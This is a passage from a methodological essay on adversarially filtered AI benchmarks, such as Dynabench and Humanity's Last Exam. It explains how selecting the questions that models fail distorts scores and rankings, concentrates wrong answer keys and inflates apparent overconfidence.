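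Comparisons between tasks are much less reliable. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), people needed about five tries and four minutes to fool a model with a question about a picture. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), people working alone needed almost 26 minutes per success, and groups of three needed 74 minutes of combined working time. However, the whole study produced only 45 successes.

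Several of the researchers behind Adversarial NLI later helped build Dynabench, a public platform where people write examples to fool models. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform's first four tasks and reports a validated error rate for each, which is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the total number of examples. The rates range from 33% for natural language inference to 44% for hate speech detection. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks because the models and writing interfaces differed. For hate speech, for example, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers.

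The 33% figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier log. About 169,000 of the 170,294 examples behind it come from Adversarial NLI, where the confirmed error rate was 9.5%. Even if models had failed on all of the thousand or so new examples, the overall rate would have been only about 10%. The two figures must use different denominators, or the 33% may describe only the newest round. A published failure rate is therefore hard to use unless readers know exactly which attempts it includes.

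### Searching for hard topics automatically

Human writers are slow. According to Kiela and colleagues, an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, against $0.50 for one from SNLI. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, replaced the writers with a language model. They define the difficulty of a set of questions by the model that does best on it:

difficulty = 1 − accuracy of the best model

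Their program looks for a topic with a high weighted sum of difficulty, the spread between the models' scores, and "novelty", which is high when the models rank in an unexpected order. To keep out obscure trivia, it considers only history, economics and science topics whose Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics, reads the relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions on each topic. The model under test answers without the articles. GPT-4 then receives the model's accuracy on each past topic and proposes five more topics that should be harder. After eight rounds, the program picks the topic with the best total score, and GPT-4 writes a larger set of questions about it. A run costs about $15. On history questions, the best model's error rate was 10% on existing human-written questions, 26% when GPT-4 proposed topics without earlier results,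 and 44% with the full search.

AutoBencher selects topics rather than individual questions, which makes its scores easier to interpret. For example, its test on the Permian extinction, one of the topics it found, includes questions the models get right as well as those they get wrong. A model's score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well it answers GPT-4's questions on that topic.

Writing new questions at the end also reduces the effect of chance. An accuracy near 50%, measured on 50 questions, has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the lowest of 40 such results is probably low partly by chance. The new questions correct for that, but the topic is still one of the worst of the 40, so the score on it is a poor measure of a model's knowledge of science in general.

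### The construction of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combined human review with a live filter that tested questions against models as they were submitted. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

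A writer entered a question with its answer and a detailed solution. A program then put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also to o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no pictures, since those two couldn't read images. Another model compared their answers with the writer's. An exact-match question, which has a short typed answer, passed this check only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model was right, to allow for a lucky guess.

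For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main text instead requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. With five options, guessing scores 20%. If one of six models answers a text question correctly, the average is 17%, so the question would pass under either rule. But a question with a picture that one of four models answers correctly has an average of 25%, so it could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

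The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. These reviewers, who had graduate degrees, scored each question and suggested improvements, and then the organisers and a group of trusted reviewers chose the best questions. They wanted questions that were hard for people too. The second-round scoring guide puts easy questions that models got wrong in a category below the level for inclusion.

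After the release, the organisers invited error reports, paid for some audits, and looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search. They removed any whose answers were easy to find online. The public test now has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private to check whether models have memorised the public ones.

Dividing 13,000 by 70,000 gives a yield of about 19%, but this isn't the share of experts' questions that the models failed.

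The log counts attempts, which almost certainly include rewrites. The guidelines encouraged writers to alter a question, for instance by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning. If a writer had only one question and defeated the models with its sixth version, the success rate in the log would be 17%, even though the writer's only question eventually succeeded.

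The writers were also trying to make the models fail, and had money and authorship to gain, so their questions were quite different from those a chemist would ask when seeking help with an experiment. An exact-match question passed only if every model failed it, so the yield is lower than any single model's failure rate on the same attempts. This rule and the rewrites make 19% too low as an estimate of how often a model fails experts' questions, while the writers' aim makes it too high. Determining which effect is larger would require the full log.

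### Bowman and Dahl against Dynabench

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting questions a model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a good benchmark. They mainly object that this filtering removes questions testing skills the model already has, even if the task depends on those skills. If the model used for filtering handles simple negation perfectly, a filtered reading test will contain no questions that test it, and a later model that can't handle simple negation will lose no points. The remaining questions may not be a valid test either, because a model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, including an incorrect answer key.

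Bowman and Dahl also argue that filtering favors models whose mistakes differ from the filter model's. In a pool of 1,000 questions, the filter model might fail 100 and a new model a different 100. The two are equally accurate, but on a test made of the filter model's failures, the new model scores 100% and the filter model scores zero. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by training a model on data the filter model never saw, so that it makes different mistakes.

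Kiela and colleagues give two main reasons for Dynabench's method. Ordinary tests saturate quickly, as GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, did within a year. Models that outscore humans on such tests also still fail simple examples that people write to challenge them, so a high score can hide serious weaknesses. The researchers add that the worst case matters more than the average one if a system is going to do critical work.

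They acknowledge that unnatural questions are "a real risk" and recommend combining adversarial questions with naturally collected ones. They suggest using several different models as filters, so that a test depends less on one model's quirks, and continuing to test on earlier rounds, so that models don't forget old skills. They admit that none of this guarantees a fair test for models that don't exist yet.

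The argument from saturation seems weak to me, because filtered tests saturate too. The best model in the original WinoGrande paper scored 79%, while people scored 94%. By 2021 another system had scored 91%, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* attributes little of the improvement to progress in common sense. The argument about hidden weaknesses is much better, but it supports looking for failures, which Bowman and Dahl don't oppose. They object to using those failures as a test for other models.

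One proposed alternative is to keep an ordinary benchmark for regular use and hold occasional competitions in which people attack several systems. Each system would be scored by how hard it was to find valid failures in it. This is close to Dynabench's idea of measuring a model by its error rate when people try to fool it, and it avoids the problem of the filter model because every system faces new questions written against it.

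*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports an experiment in which 30 to 40 people per model tried to write questions that each of four reading-comprehension models would fail, producing 700 to 820 questions per model. The model with ordinary training failed 21.4% of its questions, and the best of the models with extra training on machine-written adversarial questions failed 6.7%. That difference in failure rates is far too large to be chance, though the difference between the best model and the runner-up, which failed 9.2%, could be. At the recorded speeds, each confirmed failure took about eight minutes of writing for the model with ordinary training and 28 minutes for the best model.

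Such a competition still doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary questions, and it needs new attackers for every new model. Its advantage is that failed attacks count in the model's favor.

Some builders of hard tests still select questions that models fail, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did and as Epoch AI did for the hardest tier of FrontierMath in 2025. Others no longer do so for every test. OpenAI made sure that its own models failed the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research from April 2025. For GDPval, released that September, it asked professionals for tasks based on their real work, whether or not a model could do them.

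## How filtering lowers scores and reorders models

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question with a typed answer only if every filter model got it wrong. When Phan and colleagues ran four of those models on the finished exam, the models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% instead of zero. One reason is that a model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the original failures were due to chance. This is regression to the mean, in which items picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when retested.

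How far the score recovers depends on how consistent the model is, and a different model's score on the same items depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Items that a model has already failed

Suppose a model answers each item correctly with probability θ, which varies from item to item. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this variation. It has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean, a/(a+b), is the model's expected accuracy on the whole pool.

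Now keep only the items that the model fails on each of k independent attempts. An item with success chance θ gets through this filter with probability (1−θ)^k. Multiplying the density by that probability gives θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b+k−1), which is a Beta distribution again, with b+k in place of b. So:

expected accuracy on items failed k times = a/(a+b+k)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the model gets 4/5, or 80%, of the whole pool right. On the next attempt, it gets 4/6, or 67%, of the items it has failed once right, and 4/10, or 40%, of the items it has failed five times in a row. In a pool of 10,000 items, it would fail about 79 five times in a row. It would get about 32 of those right on the sixth try, even though they look like items it cannot do.

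This model's answers vary a lot. Setting a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 also gives 80% on the pool, but now the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most items. Its accuracy falls to 27% on items failed once and to 7% on items failed five times. A model that gave the same answer every time would score zero. Two models with the same ability can therefore get very different scores on tests made of their own failures, just because one is more consistent.

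A different model has a further advantage. Let μ be its accuracy on the pool, f the share of the pool that the filter model fails, and C the covariance, across items, between the two models' chances of success. The covariance is high when the two models find the same items hard. On items that the filter model has failed once, the new model's expected accuracy is:

μ − C/f

For a rerun of the filter model, C is simply the variance of its own θ, and the formula gives the same 67% and 27% as before. For a new model that is just as accurate and just as consistent, the score depends on the correlation between the two models' chances:

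| Model and items | Variable answers (a = 4, b = 1) | Consistent answers (a = 0.4, b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, whole pool | 80% | 80% |
| Filter model, items it failed once | 67% | 27% |
| New model, same items, correlation 0.5 | 73% | 53% |
| New model, same items, correlation 0 | 80% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the new model can outscore the filter model by 27 points or more without being any better, and it can score higher even when it is worse. If the filter model's accuracy on the pool were 85% instead of 80%, with the same consistency and a correlation of 0.5, the filter model would score 28% on the questions it had failed, and the weaker new model would score 48%.

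### A rebuilt image test

Noisy selection can bias a test even when no model takes part in the selection. In 2019, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, which suggested that the classifiers had learned the quirks of the old ones. The researchers had tried to keep the difficulty the same by measuring what share of crowdworkers agreed with each photograph's label and choosing new photographs whose shares matched those of the old ones.

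Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Each photograph's share was noisy because it came from only about ten workers, and the new candidates were less clear on average than the photographs in ImageNet. Suppose eight out of ten workers accept a photograph. If the true acceptance rates in its pool follow a beta distribution with a = 9 and b = 1, they average 90%, and the best estimate of the photograph's own rate is (9+8)/(10+10), or 85%. If the pool instead has a = 6 and b = 4, the rates average 60%, and the best estimate is (6+8)/(10+10), or 70%. So when two photographs have the same measured share, the one from the less clear pool is probably harder.

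After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. More than two thirds of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from how people had chosen the pictures.

### Eighteen models filtered against each other

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how filtering affects scores and rankings, using 18 language models and four datasets. The datasets were SNLI, its successor MNLI (which has the same task), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The researchers adapted AFLite, the algorithm that removes questions whose answers weak classifiers can predict, to filter only the test questions. They ran it three times with each model as the filter, tested all 18 models on the filtered versions,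 and averaged the results.

Stronger filter models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered by the strongest model, a variant of DeBERTa, where guessing gives about 33%. SNLI scores also fell almost to chance. Most models stayed far above chance on the two common-sense tests, perhaps because those tests were already harder and the weak classifiers could identify fewer easy questions.

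Unlike the other models, the weakest ones scored slightly higher on three of the datasets as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on rules of thumb. A weak filter keeps the questions on which those rules fail, while a strong filter answers many of them correctly and so removes them.

The order of the models also changed with the choice of filter. It changed most on MNLI and SNLI, while on the common-sense tests stronger models still tended to rank higher. Much of this instability may be noise. On the hardest version of MNLI, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%. If 1,000 questions remained, a score from a single run would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Averaging several runs would lower that somewhat, but models spread evenly over the range would be only 0.6 points apart. The ranking was fragile even before filtering, because the top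 seven models on the full MNLI test were within 1.7 points of each other.

Models dropped several places in the ranking when they took tests they had been used to filter, except for the weakest models, which had little room to fall. No model moved up, as some would have if the changes were due to chance. The researchers trained the tested copy of each model separately from the copy used as the filter, so the two shared only their base model. Filtering can therefore put a model at a disadvantage even when the filter was a different but closely related model.

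Human-written questions gave a similar result. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored near chance, which is one third, but a newly trained RoBERTa, the kind of model the writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below it. Even a model that knew nothing about the task would score at chance, so the lower score must come partly from how the questions were selected. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the 18 models had served as targets for human writers.

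The study's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the 18 models were built to classify text rather than write it. Their ranks are a poor guide to how much filtering affects today's models, so estimating that effect requires newer evidence.

### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

The first results from Humanity's Last Exam mix filter models with models that played no part in choosing the questions:

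| Model | Used as a filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The filter models' scores are close to meaningless as measures of knowledge. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so blind guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8%. GPT-4o scored less than that, and it did worse than this guessing would unless the multiple-choice questions had nine or more options on average.

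Small differences among these models are also hard to interpret. The filter let some multiple-choice questions through even if one model had answered correctly, so part of a filter model's score may come from questions it never failed. The organisers also ran most models at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, but o1 could only be run at a more random setting. By the Beta formula, a model's score recovers more on a rerun if its answers are more variable. This may explain part of o1's lead over GPT-4o, although o1 was also the stronger model.

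Phan and colleagues knew about the problem but chose not to remove the questions that filter models got right on the second run. Removing them would have lowered the scores again without any change in the models. They also warned that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". That warning applies to a move from 3% to 5%, but later changes were much larger.

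The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reports scores of 25.3% for GPT-5 and 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with margins of error under two points. By 12 February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The organisers had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 53%, even though it refused 9% of the questions.

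In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 61.4%, on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a page of independent test results. That run used a fallback model, which answers when the main one refuses. Scale AI, Phan and colleagues' partner, hosts the organisers' own leaderboard, where the top score is 54.8%. Differences in settings and in the models covered could explain the gap.

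### How much of the rise is regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can explain very little of a rise from 8% to 61%. It raises a filter model's score only once, from zero to whatever the model scores on a fresh run, which was at most 8.0% for the four filter models in the table. Running o1 again would give roughly 8% again, because that score already no longer reflects the bad luck in the original selection.

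The first results suggest that new models also gained a little on this exam by making different mistakes from the models in the filter, though in principle this gain could be large. Grok 2 scored about the same as GPT-4o, even though its developer, xAI, had no model in the filter. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer also had no model in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text questions, while o1, a model of similar strength, scored 7.8%. If different mistakes alone added 20 or 30 points, Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 should have been far ahead of GPT-4o and o1.

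That leaves about 50 points to explain. Memorisation may have contributed, since the questions have been public since early 2025, and the journal version lists later models separately for this reason. Results on the exam's private questions could show how much it contributed, but the organisers' leaderboard doesn't report any. Still, most of the rise is probably a real improvement on hard academic questions rather than memorisation. Claude Opus 5.5 also leads the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which combines several tests, and 60% of that index now rests on private questions or held-out answers.

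The gain in points is still larger than the models' improvement across everything experts might ask. Suppose an old model answers half of a pool of questions, and a new one answers the same half plus 60% of the rest. Accuracy on the pool rises from 50% to 80%, but on a test made of the old model's failures it rises from about zero to 60%. A score of 61% on Humanity's Last Exam is best read as meaning that a newer model can answer 61% of one set of questions that older models failed.

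A Stanford database records how 19 later systems did on 1,792 of the questions that Phan and colleagues collected, and the share of systems that solved a question ranges from 0% to 100%. Only 39% of the possible results are filled in, so some of these extremes may rest on one or two answers. Even so, a question that the whole panel failed in 2024 might now be easy or still unsolved, and the original filter did not distinguish between the two.

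Further selection is making scores harder to compare over time. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated version of HLE-Rolling, an evolving copy of the exam, that replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means that current models solve them, the same models will score lower on the new version. The following month Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Anyone who plots scores from these versions as a single trend could mistake the effect of new questions for a change in the models.

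### When a mixed panel helps

Kiela and colleagues suggested using several filter models. How much this helps depends on how many of the models must get an item wrong before it enters the test.

Take a pool of 10,000 items, of which 5% defeat every model. On each of the others, every model has a 5% chance of a blind spot, independently of the other models, and answers never vary between runs. Each model is then about 90% accurate on the pool. Three rules for keeping items give these results:

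| An item is kept if | Items kept | Score of a filter model | Score of an equally accurate newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only filter model fails | 975 | 0% | 46% |
| At least two of five filter models fail | 715 | 18% | 29% |
| All five filter models fail | 500 | 0% | 0% |

As the rules get stricter, the newcomer's unfair lead shrinks from 46 points to 11 and then disappears, because stricter rules remove the items that are hard for only one model, and those items distort the ranking. But no rule brings the scores close to 90%, and the strictest one makes both models look incapable. Filtering with a mixed panel can therefore make the comparison between models fairer while making the test a less accurate measure of how often each model fails.

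Humanity's Last Exam used the strictest rule for typed answers, which is consistent with the small difference between its filter models and outside models of similar strength. But the calculation assumes that models' blind spots are independent, and related models often share them. Four of the six models that checked text questions came from OpenAI, so the panel was probably less varied than its size suggests.

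*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, provides a more direct test. Professional linguists wrote sentences that a model must judge as grammatical or not. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers left the makers' strongest models off this panel so that the test wouldn't be built around the weaknesses of the models people most want to compare.

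They then checked whether selecting sentences with the panel had unfairly lowered the scores of other models from the same makers. For each maker, they rescored all the models using only the sentences that had qualified without that maker's panel model. If the selection had been unfair to a maker's models, their scores should rise on these sentences relative to other models' scores. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The best model on the full grammar test scored only 0.36.

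| Maker | Change in score relative to other models |
|---|---|
| Meta | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | +0.07 |
| xAI | +0.07 |
| Google | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | −0.01 |

The panel made no material difference for Google and OpenAI, whose models lead the grammar ranking, which is good evidence that a mixed panel can leave the top of a ranking almost unchanged. It did bias the scores of the other three makers' models. If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a shift of 0.11 equals about 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, on a test where the best score of 0.36 corresponds to only 68%. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 did worse because Grok 4.1 Fast was on the panel, though neither had taken part in the selection. Phang and colleagues had found the same inherited disadvantage in much smaller models.

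It is less clear why the panel didn't put Google's and OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o is much older than OpenAI's current models, so they may no longer make many of the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest panel member at multilingual tasks, and the linguists needed a special instruction to include sentences it got wrong, so its errors may have determined relatively few of the selections. If these guesses are right, a panel distorts a ranking least when its members are only distantly related to the models being compared, or when their errors rarely determine which items are selected.

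Burkert and colleagues' check compares models with each other, so it can't detect a bias that lowers every score equally. They chose the hardest valid sentences they had in each language, so a score of 0.36 on those doesn't measure how often a model will misjudge an ordinary sentence.

Phang and colleagues had already proposed steadying the rankings by using mixed panels or by weighting the results from several differently filtered versions of a benchmark. They noted that this would take much more computation and would still favour questions on which human annotators disagree. The M-GATE check takes much less computation because it needs only the models' existing answers and a record of which panel models answered each item incorrectly.

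## Why filtered tests collect wrong answer keys

Every model in a filter may be marked wrong on a question because the question is hard or because its official answer is wrong. The filter only compares each model's answer with the official one, so it keeps both kinds of question. When the official answer is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, and the question goes into the test. A filter therefore keeps nearly all the questions whose official answers are wrong or disputed, while it removes most of the sound ones.

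### How a few errors become many

Let e be the share of the pool with wrong keys, a the filter model's accuracy on questions with right keys, and m the chance that it matches a wrong key. By Bayes' rule:

share of wrong keys in the test = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

Assume for now that the model never matches a wrong key, so m = 0. In a pool of 10,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong keys, a model with 80% accuracy fails all 500 bad questions and 1,900 of the 9,500 sound ones. The test keeps these 2,400 questions, and 21% of them have wrong keys. A more accurate filter model increases this share. At 95% accuracy, it fails only 475 sound questions, so 500 of the 975 questions in the test, or 51%, have wrong keys.

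In practice a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, and the filter then removes the bad question:

| Chance of matching a wrong key | Wrong keys in the test, filter model 80% accurate | Wrong keys in the test, filter model 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 17% | 46% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% |

The filter raises the share of wrong keys whenever the model matches right keys more often than wrong ones, which any useful model does.

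Requiring several models to fail a question can make rankings fairer, but it also raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose 5% of the keys in the pool are wrong, and no model matches a wrong key by chance. Suppose also that 5% of the sound questions defeat every model, and that each model has an independent 5% chance of a blind spot on each of the other sound questions. Filtering with a single model then produces a test with 35% wrong keys. If all five models in a panel must fail, the share rises to 51%, because the panel removes almost all the sound questions that the single model missed through a blind spot.

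Human checks can keep such false failures out of a test, as they did for Adversarial NLI. Humanity's Last Exam had a weaker safeguard because Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both the company's agent Crow and independent subject experts. They judged that published research supported about 50% of the answers and contradicted about 30%, and that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

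FutureHouse reports the share of contradicted answers as 29 ± 3.7% (95% confidence interval). A simple random sample of 321 questions would have a margin of about 5 points, so the estimate may be less precise than reported.

One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases do not count it. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

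A model can also match a wrong key. Another question was how long an opened ampule of medicine remains usable in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US standard as requiring immediate use, and suspected that the one-hour answer came from a misleading slide in a presentation. AI research tools often find that slide and give the same answer.

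The exam's organisers then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% in that review. The estimate for the whole public exam is 15.4%, from an audit in which students from leading US universities worked through a sample of 200 questions in full. An earlier round on 200 different questions had helped the organisers find and fix common types of error.

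The organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% measure different things. FutureHouse counted an answer as wrong if peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with it. The organisers used several reviewers and let the question's author reply. They say that a reviewer sometimes found a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the organisers' rate would have been 25%, which is within the uncertainty of FutureHouse's figure.

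Both methods are biased. Some answers come from what the question writers learned in their own experiments, and a reviewer who searches the literature can wrongly reject those answers. For some multiple-choice questions, the intended answer is only the most plausible option, which a reviewer looking for a definitive source may not accept. On the other hand, the writers who defended their answers had received credit, and sometimes money, for them, and an outside reviewer may find it hard to overrule a specialist who cites unpublished work. The true error rate in these subjects is probably between 18% and 29%.

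### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the biology and chemistry questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 public questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution, the team ran several models eight times on each question, and its own experts made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and listed 689 as uncertain.

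Many of the corrections to these 1,143 questions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys. Seven models gained 8 to 12 percentage points on the corrected version of the full text-only exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the ratio of these gains implies that the wording or answer changed in about a quarter of the text questions. Some of those changes only repaired notation.

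The difference between a right and a wrong answer key can be small. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words, which a target model accepts or rejects. One question was how often the target accepts the draft's words if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, although an engineer running the test might well measure less.

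The gains probably overstate how much the original errors lowered the models' scores. The models' answers helped the team decide which questions to examine, and models also proposed some of the corrections. The team was therefore more likely to examine a wrong key if the models disagreed with it than if they had made the same mistake. This selection effect favors the models, unlike the one introduced when the exam was built.

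### Whether the filter is to blame

None of these reviews covered the same writers' questions before filtering, so the filter's role is an inference, though it fits the exam's numbers well. If 15% to 29% of the roughly 13,000 questions that passed the filter had wrong keys, that is about 2,000 to 3,800 questions, or 3% to 5% of the 70,000 attempts. Experts drafting difficult questions could easily make mistakes that often. The estimate assumes that models rarely matched wrong keys and that human reviewers later removed questions with right and wrong keys at similar rates.

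FutureHouse blames the incentives, which is a slightly different explanation. People with money at stake may have kept adding twists until the models failed, and lost track of the right answer themselves. If so, the contest created some of the errors that the filter then collected. An audit of a random sample of the rejected attempts would show how often models matched a wrong key, but separating the effect of the incentives from that of the filter would also require questions that the same experts wrote without trying to beat a model.

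Phang and colleagues came closer to isolating the filter's effect by keeping the question pool fixed and changing only the filter model. Five crowdworkers had labelled each question in the SNLI and MNLI test pools, and the official answer was the label that at least three of them chose. The stronger the filter model, the less these workers agreed on the questions that remained. Agreement was high on the questions removed in the first pass, whichever filter model was used.

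This is good evidence that filtering concentrates disputed questions, and that filtering with better models concentrates them more, but it doesn't show that the disputed answers are wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were mislabelled, ambiguous, or hard enough that careless workers made mistakes. For ambiguous questions, they suggest collecting more human labels and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide. A model would then not lose a point for choosing an answer that two people in five also chose.

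### What wrong keys do to scores

Wrong keys limit the score of a model that is always right. On the two tests in the first example, with 21% and 51% wrong keys, such a model would score 79% and 49%. If all the disputed answers in the public version of Humanity's Last Exam are wrong, the highest score it could get there is about 85%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% in October 2026, which in that case would mean it correctly answered 73% of the questions with correct keys, provided it never matched a wrong key.

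The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a fifth of a test's keys are wrong. One model gets 70% of the correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 56%. Another gets only 65% of the correctly keyed questions right, but it makes many of the same mistakes as the writers and matches 40% of the wrong keys, so it scores 60%.

Zhai and colleagues' corrections to Humanity's Last Exam changed the gaps between scores but left the models' ranking essentially the same. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7 points to 5.

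Rankings are more fragile on saturated tests, where errors in the test account for a large share of the remaining failures even without a filter. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 originally ranked third from the bottom, but ranked second from the top after reviewers had dealt with the invalid questions.

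Gains become harder to interpret as scores approach the ceiling, because a model can pass it only by matching wrong answer keys. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that scores 90% must have matched at least a third of those. It might have memorised the published answers or learned the kinds of mistakes that question writers make, neither of which would make it more useful to a chemist.

This can happen below the ceiling too, and the corrected exam offers a rough check. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the score on the original versions of the faulty questions rose by 6 points, but the score on the corrected versions rose by only 2. Some of the extra gain may come from matching wrong keys, although the newer model may also be better at guessing the intended meaning of badly worded questions. The effect on the total score was small, since Opus 4.6 gained 9 points on the original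 exam and 8 on the corrected one.

### Finding the bad items

Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, so Truong and colleagues use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to choose which questions experts should check. They start from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average contains all the test's information about a model's ability, then a better model should be more likely to answer each question correctly, and results on any two questions should be positively correlated.

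A wrong key often breaks this pattern. If it contains a common mistake, weak models match it and strong ones don't, so success on that question goes with a low total score. The researchers calculate three statistics for each question:

- the correlation between success on the question and the total score
- the average correlation between that question and each of the others, adjusted for the fact that results are only right or wrong
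- a scalability coefficient, which compares the question's overall association with the others to what chance would produce

A low or negative value flags the question for review. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. On that benchmark, all three statistics found bad questions faster than two simpler methods, but none found them all. In the best result across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged questions, though this doesn't measure what share of all bad questions the method found. Picking questions at random would be right far less often, about 9% of the time on GSM8K.

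A flagged question may still be sound. It may depend on a skill that the rest of the test hardly uses, and models that are strong overall may be weak at it. The method also can't detect a wrong key that no model ever matches, because every model then has the same result on that question and there is no correlation to calculate. This matters a great deal for filtered tests, because these are the errors a filter is most likely to keep.

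Comparing the models' answers can expose some wrong answer keys. If several unrelated models give the same answer and it differs from the key, an expert should check the question. The key may still be right, because the models may all have made the same mistake.

The most direct remedy is to have another expert answer every question that passes the filter, without seeing the key, and to keep only the questions where the expert's answer matches the key. If the expert reaches the official answer on 90% of the sound questions and 5% of those with wrong keys, this would cut the share of wrong keys in the first example from 21% to about 1.4%. It would also remove 190 of the 1,900 sound questions, probably including some of the hardest.

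## Why chosen questions make people and models look overconfident

Some tests have a model state its confidence in each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. If a test maker keeps only the questions a model fails, accuracy falls but confidence may hardly change, and the model looks overconfident whether or not it is.

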